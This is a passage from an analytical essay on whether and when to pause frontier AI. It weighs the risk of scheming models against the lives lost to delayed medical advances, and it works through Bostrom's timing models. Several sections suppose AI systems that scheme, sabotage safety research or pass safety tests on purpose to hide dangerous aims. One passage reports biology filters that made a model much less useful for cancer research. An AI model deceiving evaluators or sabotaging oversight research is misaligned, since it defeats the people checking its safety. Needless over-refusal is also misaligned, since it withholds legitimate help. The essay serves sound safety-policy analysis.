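These figures assume that a month of safety research is equally productive whenever it happens. Alexander's case for a late pause, which he called a "surgical pause" in *Pause For Thought*, depends on stronger models making that research more productive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose work Gan draws on, has also modelled how a later pause can be worth more than an earlier one.

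People who would delay early and those who would delay late disagree mainly about how much more productive safety research becomes as models improve. In Gan's scenario, with everything else unchanged, a month of pause at month 15.9 is worth as much as the first month if research has become about two and a half times as productive by then.

AI agents already seem to make research more than two and a half times as productive on problems where results can be scored. But if AI does part of the research almost instantly and people need as long as ever for the rest, research as a whole becomes two and a half times as productive only when AI can do 60% of the work. Suppose AI can do 90% of the work once a benchmark exists, but none of the work of devising one. An early delay is then still better if devising benchmarks takes up more than a third of researchers' time.

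If AI does all the late research and sabotage makes a schemer's work worthless, a 25% chance that the late model is scheming raises the necessary gain from 2.5 to 3.3 times, and a 50% chance raises it to 5 times. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) warns that help arriving late in a period of rapid AI-driven progress may come with a much higher risk of scheming.

Gan also compares start dates for a year-long pause in which the freed computing power goes to safety. If productivity stays constant, starting at once is best and lowers the probability of catastrophe by 60 percentage points. Starting at once is also best if productivity triples over the 18 months. Waiting has a clear advantage only if productivity triples and half of what researchers learn early stops working by the end. In that case, the best time to start is month 9.2, which lowers the probability by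 48 points, compared with 45 for starting at once.

That is a small benefit from waiting, and a late pause is easy to mistime. Alexander acknowledged in 2023 that nobody may know when AI is about to become dangerous. In Gan's scenario, half the range of capability falls in the last three months, so a company that misjudged its position by a few months could miss the pause.

### Pausing training without pausing use

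A pause on training stops developers from making stronger models but lets them keep using existing ones for research, which a pause on use would prevent. Anthropic has its Claude models write research code, generate training data, monitor other agents and help assess new models, and it could continue all of this while training nothing new.

Suppose today's model does one unit of safety research a month. The next model, which is ready to train, would do three, and a dangerous model would follow six months later. This example leaves out training time and human researchers.

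| Policy | Safety research done before the dangerous model arrives |
|---|---|
| No pause | 18 units in 6 months |
| Pause on training for a year | 30 units in 18 months |
| Pause on training and on use for a year | 18 units in 18 months |

The pause on training reduces the research done each month, as Belrose feared, but it increases the total done before the dangerous model is built, only if nobody else builds that model in the meantime. If a rival built it after six months anyway, the paused company would have done 6 units of research by then instead of 18.

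OpenAI's first response to the Hugging Face break-in included pausing research runs in which frontier models could execute code. AI agents that run safety experiments also need to execute code.

The wording of a training pause also affects which safety research could continue. Chen and colleagues' agents tested each method by training a small model for half an hour, which would be illegal under a ban on all training but not under a ban on training stronger frontier models. Sonnet 5's work on Opus 4.8 is harder to classify because it changed the aims of an unfinished frontier model but was not meant to make the model more capable. Exempting such work would allow some of the most useful safety research to continue, but inspectors would have to check that companies did not use the exemption to make their models more capable.

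The possibility of scheming makes it harder to choose between pausing training and pausing use. A pause on training guards against the next model, but if the current model is already scheming, it will continue to work on safety research for another year. A pause on use would prevent that model from sabotaging the research, but if the model is honest, the pause would stop its research too. A developer can compromise by giving the model only work whose results people can verify and keeping it away from its successor's training data.

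## Postponing medical advances: the claim that delay costs lives

Accelerationists care more about using better models for medicine than for safety research, because if precautions delay an AI-developed cure by a year, people die of the disease during that year. These deaths belong in *C*, the cost in the decision rule.

### Andreessen's claim and Pierson's answer

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called the deaths that a suppressed AI could have prevented "a form of murder". Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, thinks medicine is in the stone age compared with what people and machines could achieve together. He expects AI to fix causes of death including car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, a critic of the technology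 industry, reports that accelerationists also speak of an "invisible graveyard", meaning the people faster progress might have saved.

The day after the manifesto came out, a columnist at Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine, and what Andreessen thought about the lives that AI might end. The first question has become harder to dismiss, because a rule that slows every frontier model also slows the ones that medical researchers use. The second question applies directly to scheming. If delaying a cure is a form of murder, so is releasing a model that goes on to kill people, and one has to compare how many deaths each would cause.

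Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, hopes that the most powerful AI will arrive late, although she would gain more than most people from a quick cure for cancer. She wrote *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* for The Atlantic in June 2026, when she was 35. She carries a mutation that gives women a one in four risk of breast cancer by the age of 40, double the average woman's lifetime risk. Her mother, who has the same mutation, was diagnosed at 45, and Pierson had her own ovaries removed a few weeks before the essay appeared. Her early mentor was Dario Amodei, who then worked in a laboratory developing early tests for cancer.

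One of Pierson's reasons is that she doesn't expect AI to cure cancer soon. AI has advanced fastest in fields such as chess, mathematics and coding, where a system can generate endless data, experiment freely and see the results exactly. Data on cancer come from laboratory experiments and clinical trials, which take time, and nobody may experiment freely on patients. She also thinks that scientists have not yet made full use of existing AI. She is certain that AI will contribute to a cure, and if curing cancer were its only effect, she would welcome more powerful systems.

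Her other reason is that the same systems will change much besides medicine, and she thinks institutions are far from ready. According to AI Brief's *AI professor argues cancer promise does not justify rushing frontier AI* (2026), she would accept a longer wait for medical gains so that society has time to deal with AI's effects on work, inequality, surveillance, warfare and people's sense of meaning. Since that list does not include scheming, even someone who thinks scheming very unlikely could weigh this benefit of delay against the deaths.

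But Pierson can accept this risk only for herself. A patient with a year to live might reasonably choose differently, and a government that slowed AI would be choosing for both of them. Her essay shows that someone with much to lose can prefer delay, but estimating the total loss requires adding up the losses of everyone affected.

### Counting the deaths

In 2025, 63 million people died, according to Our World in Data, or about 173,000 a day. A delay costs

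lives lost = *D* × *s* × *t*,

where *D* is the number of deaths a year, *s* is the share of them that AI would eventually prevent, and *t* is the number of years by which the delay really postpones that prevention.

| Share AI would eventually prevent | Prevention a full year later | Prevention three months later |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 630,000 deaths | 160,000 deaths |
| 10% | 6.3 million | 1.6 million |
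| 50% | 31.5 million | 7.9 million |

Cancer kills almost 10 million people a year. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei suggested that powerful AI might cut cancer deaths by 95%, which would prevent about 15% of all deaths. The 10% row is roughly two thirds of that reduction from cancer alone. To reach 50%, AI would also have to prevent most deaths from heart disease or from several other leading causes of death.

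These totals don't depend on how quickly the benefits arrive. Suppose the share of deaths that AI prevents rises steadily from zero to 10% over 20 years, or by half a percentage point a year. A one-year delay makes that share half a point lower in each of those 20 years. Together, these losses equal 10% of one year's deaths, which is again 6.3 million lives, spread over two decades.

The length of a pause can be very different from *t*. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to pre-training postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. If medical capabilities slip by the same amount, the delay leads to between 35,000 and 52,000 deaths in the 10% case. Multiplying by the full six weeks would give about 725,000.

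### Drugs in trials by late 2026

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI by October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. Three such drugs were close to approval or in phase 3, the large trials that usually come last.

| Drug and disease | Results so far | What comes next |
|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib, for psoriasis | Clear or almost clear skin in 69% to 71% of patients, against 11% to 13% on placebo | FDA decision in early 2027 |
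| Rentosertib, for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (scarring of the lungs) | Lung capacity up 98.4 ml on the top dose and down 20.3 ml on placebo | Phase 3 trial of about 320 patients, with results around October 2029 |
| GB-0895, for severe asthma | None yet from phase 3 | Two trials of 786 people each, with results in late 2028 or early 2029 |

Rentosertib is the best test of Andreessen's claim, because the disease often kills and AI chose both the protein to attack and the molecule to attack it with. The result in the table comes from a 12-week trial of 71 patients. As *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* explains, the researchers divided them equally among three dosing schedules and a placebo, so each group's average comes from about 18 people. The improvement exceeds the roughly 80 ml that doctors consider meaningful to a patient, but a trial this small and short can't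 show whether the drug helps patients live longer.

AI saved about one and a half to three and a half years at the start of rentosertib's development. Getting from the choice of protein to a molecule ready for safety tests took about 18 months, compared with the usual three to five years, according to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*. Developing a drug can take up to 15 years and cost $2.6 billion, according to *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026). One of rentosertib's lead investigators expects approval three or four years after the start of phase 3 in September 2026, if all goes well.

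Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug, is further along in development, but it is weaker evidence that delaying AI costs lives. Psoriasis seldom kills, and AI was only part of how Nimbus discovered the drug, since the company combined machine learning with physics-based simulations. Nimbus's head of research told a trade publication that he would not call zasocitinib the first AI-approved drug.

Other candidates have failed, including a treatment for the nerve disease ALS that Verge Genomics identified using AI, which did not get beyond an early trial. AI drugs have tended to do better than others in phase 1, which mainly tests safety, but Bilodeau warns that the advantage may not last. By the FDA's figures, about 70% of all drugs pass phase 1, 33% pass phase 2 and 25% to 30% pass phase 3, so between 6% and 7% pass all three. If AI raised the phase 1 rate to 85% and the other rates stayed the same,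 about 8% would pass all three. AI would help much more by improving the results of phase 2, where researchers first learn whether a drug seems to work.

General-purpose models have only recently begun to contribute to drug design. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported laboratory tests of proteins based on designs by GPT-6.2 and found evidence of binding to all five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to a report in UA.News. That rate is useful to a laboratory that can make and test dozens of designs at once. But specialised models helped to supply and choose the sequences. A protein that binds to its target must also be tested for safety and effectiveness in people before it can be used as a drug.

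### What trials, regulators and factories add

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei speculated that clinical trials might take about a year once AI designs better drugs. Ruxandra Teslo, who has a doctorate in genomics and co-founded a project to make trials cheaper and faster, objects in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026) that he conflates a trial's chance of success with its speed. She expects AI to raise the chance of success, which is now about 10% for a drug entering trials, but a better drug doesn't make patients enrol sooner or a slow disease progress faster.

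Her main example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens the bones. Researchers can test treatments on rats whose ovaries have been removed, which lose bone much as women do after menopause and whose response to a drug predicts the human response. Most fields lack evidence like this. In the data Teslo uses, osteoporosis drugs therefore pass phase 3 in 83.7% of cases, compared with 57.8% for all diseases, though the latter is roughly double the FDA's figure. But fractures are rare and unpredictable, so a trial needs 10,000 to 16,000 people and three to five years to show that a drug prevents them. Such a trial costs between $500 million and $1 billion, and only two drugs remain in late-stage development.

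Amodei's idea is sounder for diseases that change quickly. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. Recruitment then takes less time, and researchers can stop a trial early if the benefit is overwhelming. AI can also match patients to trials, choose hospitals and draft documents for regulators. Teslo considers these savings marginal. A larger saving would come from surrogate endpoints, early measurements such as bone density that reliably predict whether a patient will benefit. AI could help find them, but getting bone density approved took 12 years, mainly because companies held the data separately and few had a reason to pay for the work.

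Manufacturing and distribution come after approval. Scientists designed the first Covid-19 vaccines very quickly, but testing them, making billions of doses and getting them to people took far longer. A medicine that needs new factories or trained specialists would take longer still to reach most patients who need it.

None of this refutes Andreessen. Suppose it takes two years to discover a medicine and eight to test and distribute it. If a pause postpones the discovery by a year, patients get the medicine in year 11 instead of year 10, so *t* is one year. *t* would be the same if testing and distribution took 20 years. Slow trials postpone the benefits of AI, but they don't by themselves make a delay less harmful.

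A pause in AI delays a medicine by less than the length of the pause only if the medicine would have had to wait anyway. If hospitals can test 100 new drugs a year and existing tools already supply 120, extra candidates from a better model join a queue, and postponing them causes deaths only to the extent that they are better than the drugs ahead of them. Researchers can also use the pause to collect data. Teslo points out that AI needs data from human patients to design better drugs, and that small early trials are the best source. If a year's pause lets researchers collect data that would have taken them four months to collect after the new model arrived, *t*, the delay to the medicine, falls to eight months.

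Governments could make up for some of the delay in medical advances by reforming clinical trials. In Australia, most early trials need only an ethics committee's approval and a notice to the regulator, and industry leaders told Teslo that sites there can start about twice as fast as in the United States. An accelerationist can fairly reply that governments should speed up both trials and AI. But if a country adopts the reform only because it has slowed AI, the lives saved by the reform should be subtracted from those lost to the delay.

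### Amodei's forecast and the sceptics

Amodei predicted that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, enough in his view to defeat most major diseases. That period begins only once "powerful AI" exists, and he allows for the time that animal experiments and clinical trials take, as Shimabukuro (2026) points out. The forecast does not imply that any model on sale in 2026 would speed up biology this much.

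Amodei repeated his hopes for AI in November 2026, when he explained why Anthropic should not stop. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

The physician Javorsky (2026), in *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer*, argues that poor data, badly aligned incentives, regulation and the complexity of living tissue hold medicine back, rather than a lack of intelligence. By some estimates, medical knowledge took 50 years to double in the 1950s and 73 days by 2020, yet the number of new drugs approved each year has stayed flat for decades. The five-year survival rate for oesophageal cancer was about 20% when her father was diagnosed in 2011 and is now 21.9%. Javorsky works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, so she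 has a reason to doubt AI's benefits, just as Amodei has a commercial reason to believe in them.

Her figures show that more knowledge has not been enough, but they are weaker evidence about AI that can reason over all of that knowledge, which no human scientist has time to read. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, agrees with her about incentives but thinks that beating cancer will also take deeper forms of AI. He cites David Ricks, the head of the drug company Eli Lilly, who says that language models learn human language and not the language of chemistry, physics and biology. If Marcus is right, intelligence is one of the bottlenecks, but a larger language model may not have the kind that is needed.

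None of these sceptics gives a percentage to compare with Amodei's. Pierson reports that most of the AI experts in a survey she advised on expect slower progress than the heads of the AI companies do. If the sceptics are right that a cure depends mainly on trials and data, *s* is perhaps closer to 1% than to 50% for the part of medicine that frontier AI can change, and a delay causes correspondingly few deaths.

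The accelerationist case also depends on AI that could be dangerous. A debate at the policy newsletter Slow Boring showed that Amodei's hopes of progress against cancer rely on AI that trains better AI until it is capable enough to solve almost anything. AI that can do a century of biology in a decade could also do far more damage if it were scheming. Anyone who takes a high *s* from Amodei's forecast should therefore not pair it with the low *r* that would suit a chatbot.

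### If only frontier training stops

A pause need not take existing AI away from doctors and scientists. At the University of California, San Francisco, a model reads mammograms and identifies the women at highest risk so they can have follow-up care the same day, according to UCSF's *How New AI Cuts Breast Cancer Screening Time for High-Risk Women* (2026). Work of this kind would continue unchanged, as would the trials of rentosertib and zasocitinib and the use of AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts protein shapes. Pierson's doctoral students, who already describe their ideas in plain English and leave the programming to AI, could keep doing so.

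Let *g* be the part of AI's eventual medical benefit that depends on models better than today's. The loss is *D* × *s* × *g* × *t*. If AI would eventually prevent 10% of deaths and a third of that benefit needs better models, a year's postponement would lead to 2.1 million deaths instead of 6.3 million. Someone who shares Amodei's view would put *g* close to 1, because nearly everything Amodei forecasts comes from systems that don't exist yet. Javorsky, who thinks that targeted tools already deliver real medical value, would put it much lower.

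A slowdown may even make existing AI easier to get. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes slowing development by moving computing power out of capability research. In its illustration, the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%, which would give hospitals and laboratories access to more than twice as much. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a somewhat stricter version, starting in January 2027, would postpone an explosive acceleration of AI progress by a year. During that year, a medical researcher who now has to ration the use of a model could run many more analyses. Andreessen's claim that "any deceleration" costs lives is therefore too broad. A slowdown that gives researchers more use of present models could save lives at first and cost them only later, when better models would have arrived.

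The effect on medicine also depends on how the rule is worded. A ban on training general-purpose frontier models would still allow developers to build a successor to AlphaFold. A ban on all large training runs might prevent that too, while adding very little protection against scheming, because a model that only predicts how proteins fold is unlikely to scheme.

Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, argues that people who want fast progress should favour pacing. His slogan is "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". The argument is plausible if haste leads to an accident and the accident to a long shutdown. If a planned year of pacing lowers the chance of a ten-year shutdown by 10 percentage points, it prevents one year of delay on average. This offsets the planned year, so the expected net delay to medical advances is zero.

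Those numbers are invented, and recent events only partly support Rao. As Pierson observes, Claude Fable 5's first biology filters made it far less useful for cancer research than weaker models, so a smoother release would have helped researchers sooner. But Anthropic had held back Mythos Preview for nine weeks, and that did not prevent the government's order against Fable 5. Pacing protects progress only if companies and governments use the time to settle such questions beforehand.

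### The credence that justifies a year's delay

When lives stand on both sides of the decision rule, nobody has to put a price on them. If a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive, the break-even credence for a delay whose only cost is deaths is

*p** = (*D* × *s* × *t*) / ((*r* − *r′*) × 8 billion).

The middle and last columns both assume a delay that postpones medical progress by a full year. The delay lowers a schemer's chance of causing a catastrophe from 20% to 10% in the middle column, as in the first worked example, but only to 19% in the last column.

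| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Break-even credence if the delay removes 10 points | If it removes 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 0.8% | 8% |
| 50% | 4% | 39% |

At a credence of 25%, the delay prevents more deaths than it causes in every case except the last. At 1%, it does so only if AI would prevent few deaths or the year improves safety a lot, and the margin in the 10% row is narrow. The accelerationist claim can therefore be decisive for people who think scheming is unlikely, and also for people who are quite worried about it but think that AI will transform medicine and that a year of safety work will achieve little.

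Some of the assumptions favour the accelerationists. If existing models stay in use and *t* × *g* comes to three months, every credence in the table falls to a quarter of its value, which takes the last one from 39% to about 10%. A scheming model might also never deliver the cures. If only an honest model would, that change alone lowers the 39% to 28% and hardly affects the smaller figures.

Other assumptions in the table favour delay. If the catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity instead of everyone, all the break-even credences rise tenfold. The last one then exceeds 100%, so no credence would justify the delay in that case. The table also leaves out rivals. If another company builds the dangerous model during the year, patients may still get their cures on time, but the delay may protect nobody.

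The deaths add much more to *C* than the lost services that Gan's models measure. At Jones's value of $10 million a life, 6.3 million deaths come to $63 trillion, nearly 50 times the invented figure of $1.3 trillion for what customers would lose under the policy of learning first. Even at a share of 1%, the deaths would cost almost five times as much as the services. An estimate of the cost of a long pause may therefore leave out the largest item if it includes only lost revenue and services.

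Extra training, monitoring and readable reasoning hardly postpone a model, so they add almost nothing to the lives lost through delay. A 24-hour review before internal use would lead to at most 17,300 deaths in the 10% case, and only if it delayed medical advances everywhere by a full day. To justify that loss at a 10% credence that the model is a schemer, the review would have to reduce the danger from a schemer by about 0.002 percentage points.

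Counting deaths gives every life equal weight, however many years the person had left. A cancer patient saved by a new drug at 70 might live another 15 years, while the average person would lose perhaps 45 in a catastrophe. Counting years of life instead of deaths therefore lowers the break-even credences to about a third of their earlier values. But if AI could slow or stop ageing, each person it saved might gain far more than 15 years, and counting years could raise the break-even credences instead.

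## How long to wait: Bostrom's calculations of 2003 and 2026

If AI could stop people ageing, delaying it would harm people now alive far more than the late arrival of a few cures would. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculates how long they should then wait for safer AI. In many of his cases, the best wait before launching superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people, is a few years or less, even if the launch might well kill everyone. In 2003, by contrast, he argued that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

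Bostrom's two results differ mainly in whom he counts. His 2003 argument takes an impersonal view, which counts every life that might ever be lived, while his 2026 paper takes a person-affecting view, which counts only people who already exist.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

Bostrom's 2003 argument begins with what humanity loses through delay. The supercluster of galaxies containing the Milky Way has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10¹⁰ people living for a century each, humanity would lose about 30 trillion potential lives for every second it delayed settling them. That seems to call for the fastest possible progress.

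Extinction, however, forgoes all of those lives, and galaxies last for billions of years. Suppose a settled supercluster would produce the same value every year for *L* years. A delay of *d* years loses a share *d*/*L* of the total, and cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point gains at least 1% of it. The delay is therefore worthwhile up to at least

*d* = 0.01 × *L*.

If *L* is a billion years, *d* is ten million years. If humanity would otherwise have a 50% chance of surviving, one extra percentage point raises the expected total by 2%, which is worth a delay of about twenty million years.

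This result is less robust than its size suggests, because it gives a life in a billion years the same weight as a life today. Anyone who discounts the future by 3% a year should accept a delay of only about four months for the same one-point reduction in risk. The result also assumes that nothing else endangers humanity during the wait. If other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, ten years of waiting add about one percentage point of risk, which cancels the reduction.

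Bostrom cites a simple model by Binder (2021) that includes such dangers. On the impersonal view, people should wait as long as the yearly fall in AI risk exceeds the yearly chance that something else destroys a future they would otherwise have had. If AI risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, while other dangers stay at 0.1% a year, they should wait 29 years, by which time AI risk is just under 1%.

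Bostrom noted in 2003 that people who care only about the living would reach a different answer. Speed matters much more to them because they have to weigh extinction against the chance of dying of old age before the new technology arrives. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom calculates how much more it matters.

### Launching now or never

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise prove fatal. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. He assumes that superintelligence, if the launch succeeds, would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Life expectancy would then be 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If *P* is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching beats never launching when

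(1 − *P*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *P* below about 97%.

Nearly all of that tolerance for risk comes from the assumption about ageing. If superintelligence raised the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. If life after the launch were also twice as good, that limit would be 67%.

The 97% figure does not justify launching today, because a later launch could be safer, just as a patient who needs an operation can wait for a better surgeon. Most of the paper is about how long to wait.

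### The timing rule

Write *m*₀ for the yearly death rate before the launch, which is 1/40 or 2.5%, and *m*₁ for the rate after a successful one, 1/1,400 or about 0.07%. Waiting one more year changes an average person's expected years of life in these ways:

- The person may die before the launch, which loses *m*₀ × (1 − *P*)/*m*₁ years.
- The person gets one more year of ordinary life before the gamble.
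- The launch becomes safer. If the risk falls by Δ*P*, this adds Δ*P*/*m*₁ years.

Waiting pays if the gains exceed the loss. Multiplying everything by *m*₁ gives the rule:

Δ*P* > *m*₀(1 − *P*) − *m*₁.

At a risk of 20%, the right-hand side is 0.025 × 0.8 − 0.0007, or 0.0193. People should therefore wait as long as safety research lowers the risk by more than about 1.9 percentage points a year.

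Bostrom's appendix gets the same result by a different route. He assumes that the risk falls by a constant proportion *g* each year, which corresponds to a continuous rate *r* = −ln(1 − *g*), and finds the launch date that maximises life expectancy. The yearly fall at any moment is *rP*. Putting that into the rule shows that the wait should end when the risk reaches

*P** = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

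With progress of 10% a year, *r* is 0.105 and *P** is 18.6%. Going from 20% to 18.6% takes eight months, which is the wait Bostrom reports for this case.

If the risk falls as expected, the rule in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* does not postpone the launch forever, because the best remaining wait shrinks by a year with every year that passes. One reader suspects otherwise in a comment on the paper, arguing that if the best wait today is three years, it will be three years again next year, because people will still have 40 years left to live on average. That would be true only if safety research made no progress.

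### Waits under different assumptions

The table gives Bostrom's best waits for a range of starting risks.

| Yearly fall in risk, as a share of its current level | Risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
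| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The figure of 31.4 years corrects a misprint in Bostrom's table, which has 14.3. A reader who reprogrammed the model noticed the error, and Bostrom's formula confirms it.

A very long wait is best only when the starting risk is high and safety progress is slow. With fast progress, the safety work is soon done. If progress is very slow, waiting reduces the risk so little that most people would be better off with an early launch, unless the risk is extreme. If safety research achieves nothing, the best choice is to launch at once for every risk in this table, but never to launch if the risk is 99%.

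Discounting changes the results in a direction that depends on how good life after the launch would be. The rule extends easily to cover both discounting and quality of life, and it gives the following thresholds for a risk of 20%.

| Assumption | Yearly fall in risk that justifies waiting |
|---|---|
| No discounting, life equally good after the launch | 1.9 points |
| 3% discounting, life equally good | 1.3 points |
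| No discounting, life twice as good | 2.0 points |
| 3% discounting, life twice as good | 2.9 points |

Discounting the future favours waiting if the only gain would be a longer life, because the extra centuries are far off and count for little. If life would also be much better, people who discount the future have reason to wait less, because they want the improvement to start soon. With progress of 10% a year and a starting risk of 50%, the best wait is 11.3 years with discounting alone and 6.7 years if life would also be twice as good.

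Few people would stake their remaining life on a coin toss that might double it, so Bostrom gives each additional year of life less value than the one before, using a typical estimate from health economics. Combined with discounting and a doubled quality of life, this lengthens the wait from 6.7 years to 8.4. Even on these fairly cautious assumptions, people who care only about themselves and others now living would do best to launch while there is still a 20.6% chance that everyone dies.

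People also differ widely from the average. At a risk of 20%, someone with ten years left, and so a death rate of about 10% a year, should wait only if the risk is falling by at least 7.9 percentage points a year. For someone with 60 years left, 1.3 points are enough. If the risk falls by 10% of its value each year, the older person should want to launch immediately and the younger one in about four years.

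Bostrom adds that giving extra weight to the worst-off would usually favor an earlier launch, since the old, sick and poor have less to lose and less time to wait. A later launch would be favored if a life is complete at about 70 and further years add little, because superintelligence would then offer the old much less, while an early launch could deprive the young of years that everyone agrees are valuable. Bostrom rejects that view, arguing that long life seems unattractive today mainly because old age brings illness and loneliness.

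### A brief pause before full deployment

The calculations so far assume that safety research advances at a constant rate. Bostrom, for the same reasons as Alexander, expects it to speed up once a superintelligent system exists but is not yet widely used. In his examples, the risk falls by 70% a year for the first 3.6 months and 25% a year for the next 12 months. After that, most of the easy discoveries have been made, and progress slows to 5% or 10% a year and eventually to 2%.

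Over those first 1.3 years the risk falls by nearly half, for example from 20% to 10.5%. If the system were ready today and later progress ran at 5% a year, the best pause would be 3.6 months for a starting risk of 5%, 1.3 years for 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for 80%.

Bostrom also lets people choose how soon the system arrives. He sums up the policy of getting it quickly and then pausing before launch as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose the system would normally take five years to build, and risk would start at 20% and fall by 10% a year in the meantime. People would do best to have the system immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. If they instead waited five years for it to arrive, the best pause would be a further 3.6 months, and they would launch four years later.

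The risk at launch is about 10.5% on the faster schedule and 8.2% on the slower one. On the person-affecting view, the ordinary deaths during four years of delay outweigh that reduction of 2.3 percentage points. By the 2003 calculation, the same reduction would justify a delay of 23 million years.

The best length for the pause also depends on the death rate while it lasts. AI just short of superintelligence could raise that rate by helping people make biological weapons or start a war. If the rate doubled, the 1.3-year pause for a 20% risk would shrink to about seven months. If a medical breakthrough instead cut deaths to the level Bostrom expects after a successful launch, and people discounted the future by only 1.5% a year, the best pause would grow to about five years. An accelerationist who expects today's AI to transform medicine therefore has less reason to hurry towards stronger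 AI.

### Where scheming enters

Bostrom's *P* covers every way the launch could kill everyone. To isolate scheming, we again assume that a schemer would cause a catastrophe with probability 75% and an honest model never would, so *P* is 0.75 times the credence in scheming. Without discounting, Bostrom's basic rule then gives these results.

| Yearly fall in risk, as a share of its current level | Credence above which waiting pays | Best wait at a credence of 25% | Best wait at 10% |
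|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | none | none |
| 10% | just under 25% | 3 weeks | none |
| 50% | 4.5% | 2.5 years | 14 months |
| 90% | 1.4% | 15 months | 10 months |

At a credence of 1%, the best wait is zero in every row. At higher credences, the best wait depends heavily on how quickly safety research reduces the risk. Two people who both put the credence at 10% can disagree about whether to wait at all if one expects the risk to halve each year and the other expects it to fall by a tenth each year.

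Scheming also makes that speed hard to measure. In one version of the model, developers test the system repeatedly, and a system that would cause a catastrophe with probability 80% fails each test 80% of the time. Such tests usually help. In one scenario, they lower the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5% but add a year and a half to the wait.

A scheming AI would pass safety tests on purpose. Suppose a system is equally likely to carry a risk of 5% or 80%, and it passes three tests in a row. If its chance of failing each test equals its risk, the probability that it is the dangerous kind falls to less than 1%, and the overall risk is about 6%. If the dangerous kind is a schemer that always passes, the three results provide almost no information, and the overall risk is still about 45%. A developer that assumed the first case when the second was true would launch with far too much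 confidence.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström makes a similar point against Amodei, who has said that everyone in the room would know if a data centre held the equivalent of a country of geniuses. Häggström replies that a misaligned superintelligence might well understand its situation and hide its aims or its intelligence.

Doubt about progress can also favour launching immediately. If no known method works against schemers and none ever will, waiting loses lives and gains nothing, so the person-affecting rule favours an immediate launch unless the risk is above 97%. Waiting makes sense only for people who think that somebody will find a method that works, and that they will recognise it.

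### A bargain that kills a known share of humanity

In a footnote, Bostrom writes that *P* can also stand for the share of humanity expected to die. In the discussion below *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader argues that this definition makes a 97% chance that everyone dies exactly as good as killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would call the certain killing monstrous. Yet anybody who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer it to the gamble, because the survivors could have children. The reader concludes that the gamble must be even worse.

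Bostrom answers that the 97% only marks the risk below which launching raises life expectancy, and was never meant as an acceptable risk. His later models include some of the factors that the simple one omits. He also thinks that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting a technology go ahead, even if the expected results are the same. A lottery also gives some people 1,400 years and others none, which matters to those who care about equal outcomes as well as equal chances.

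The reader replies that the later models have the same problem, though with lower numbers. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch is after about nine years, when the risk is still 32%. Average life expectancy is then 774 years. In the equivalent bargain, where the same share of people is certain to die, more than 2.5 billion people would be killed.

Bostrom's distinction between killing and allowing has some force, but it is weaker here than in most cases, because a company that launches a system it believes has a 32% chance of killing everyone is doing more than allowing deaths. The comparison shows that a gain in average life expectancy does not entitle anyone to impose the risk. It does not show that delay is harmless, because people also die while waiting.

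### Children, future generations and consent

Surgery normally endangers only the patient, who has agreed to it. Jan Kulveit, another critic in the same discussion, objects that Bostrom's analysis leaves out most of what people want, such as happy lives for their children, a world that does not end, and a world they can understand.

In the paper, Bostrom expects concern for family to make little difference overall. Grandparents may accept a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, but the young may want an earlier one to save their parents and grandparents. This argument holds for relatives who are already alive, since the model counts both sides, but not for children not yet born, because no one's wish for an earlier launch offsets the concern for them.

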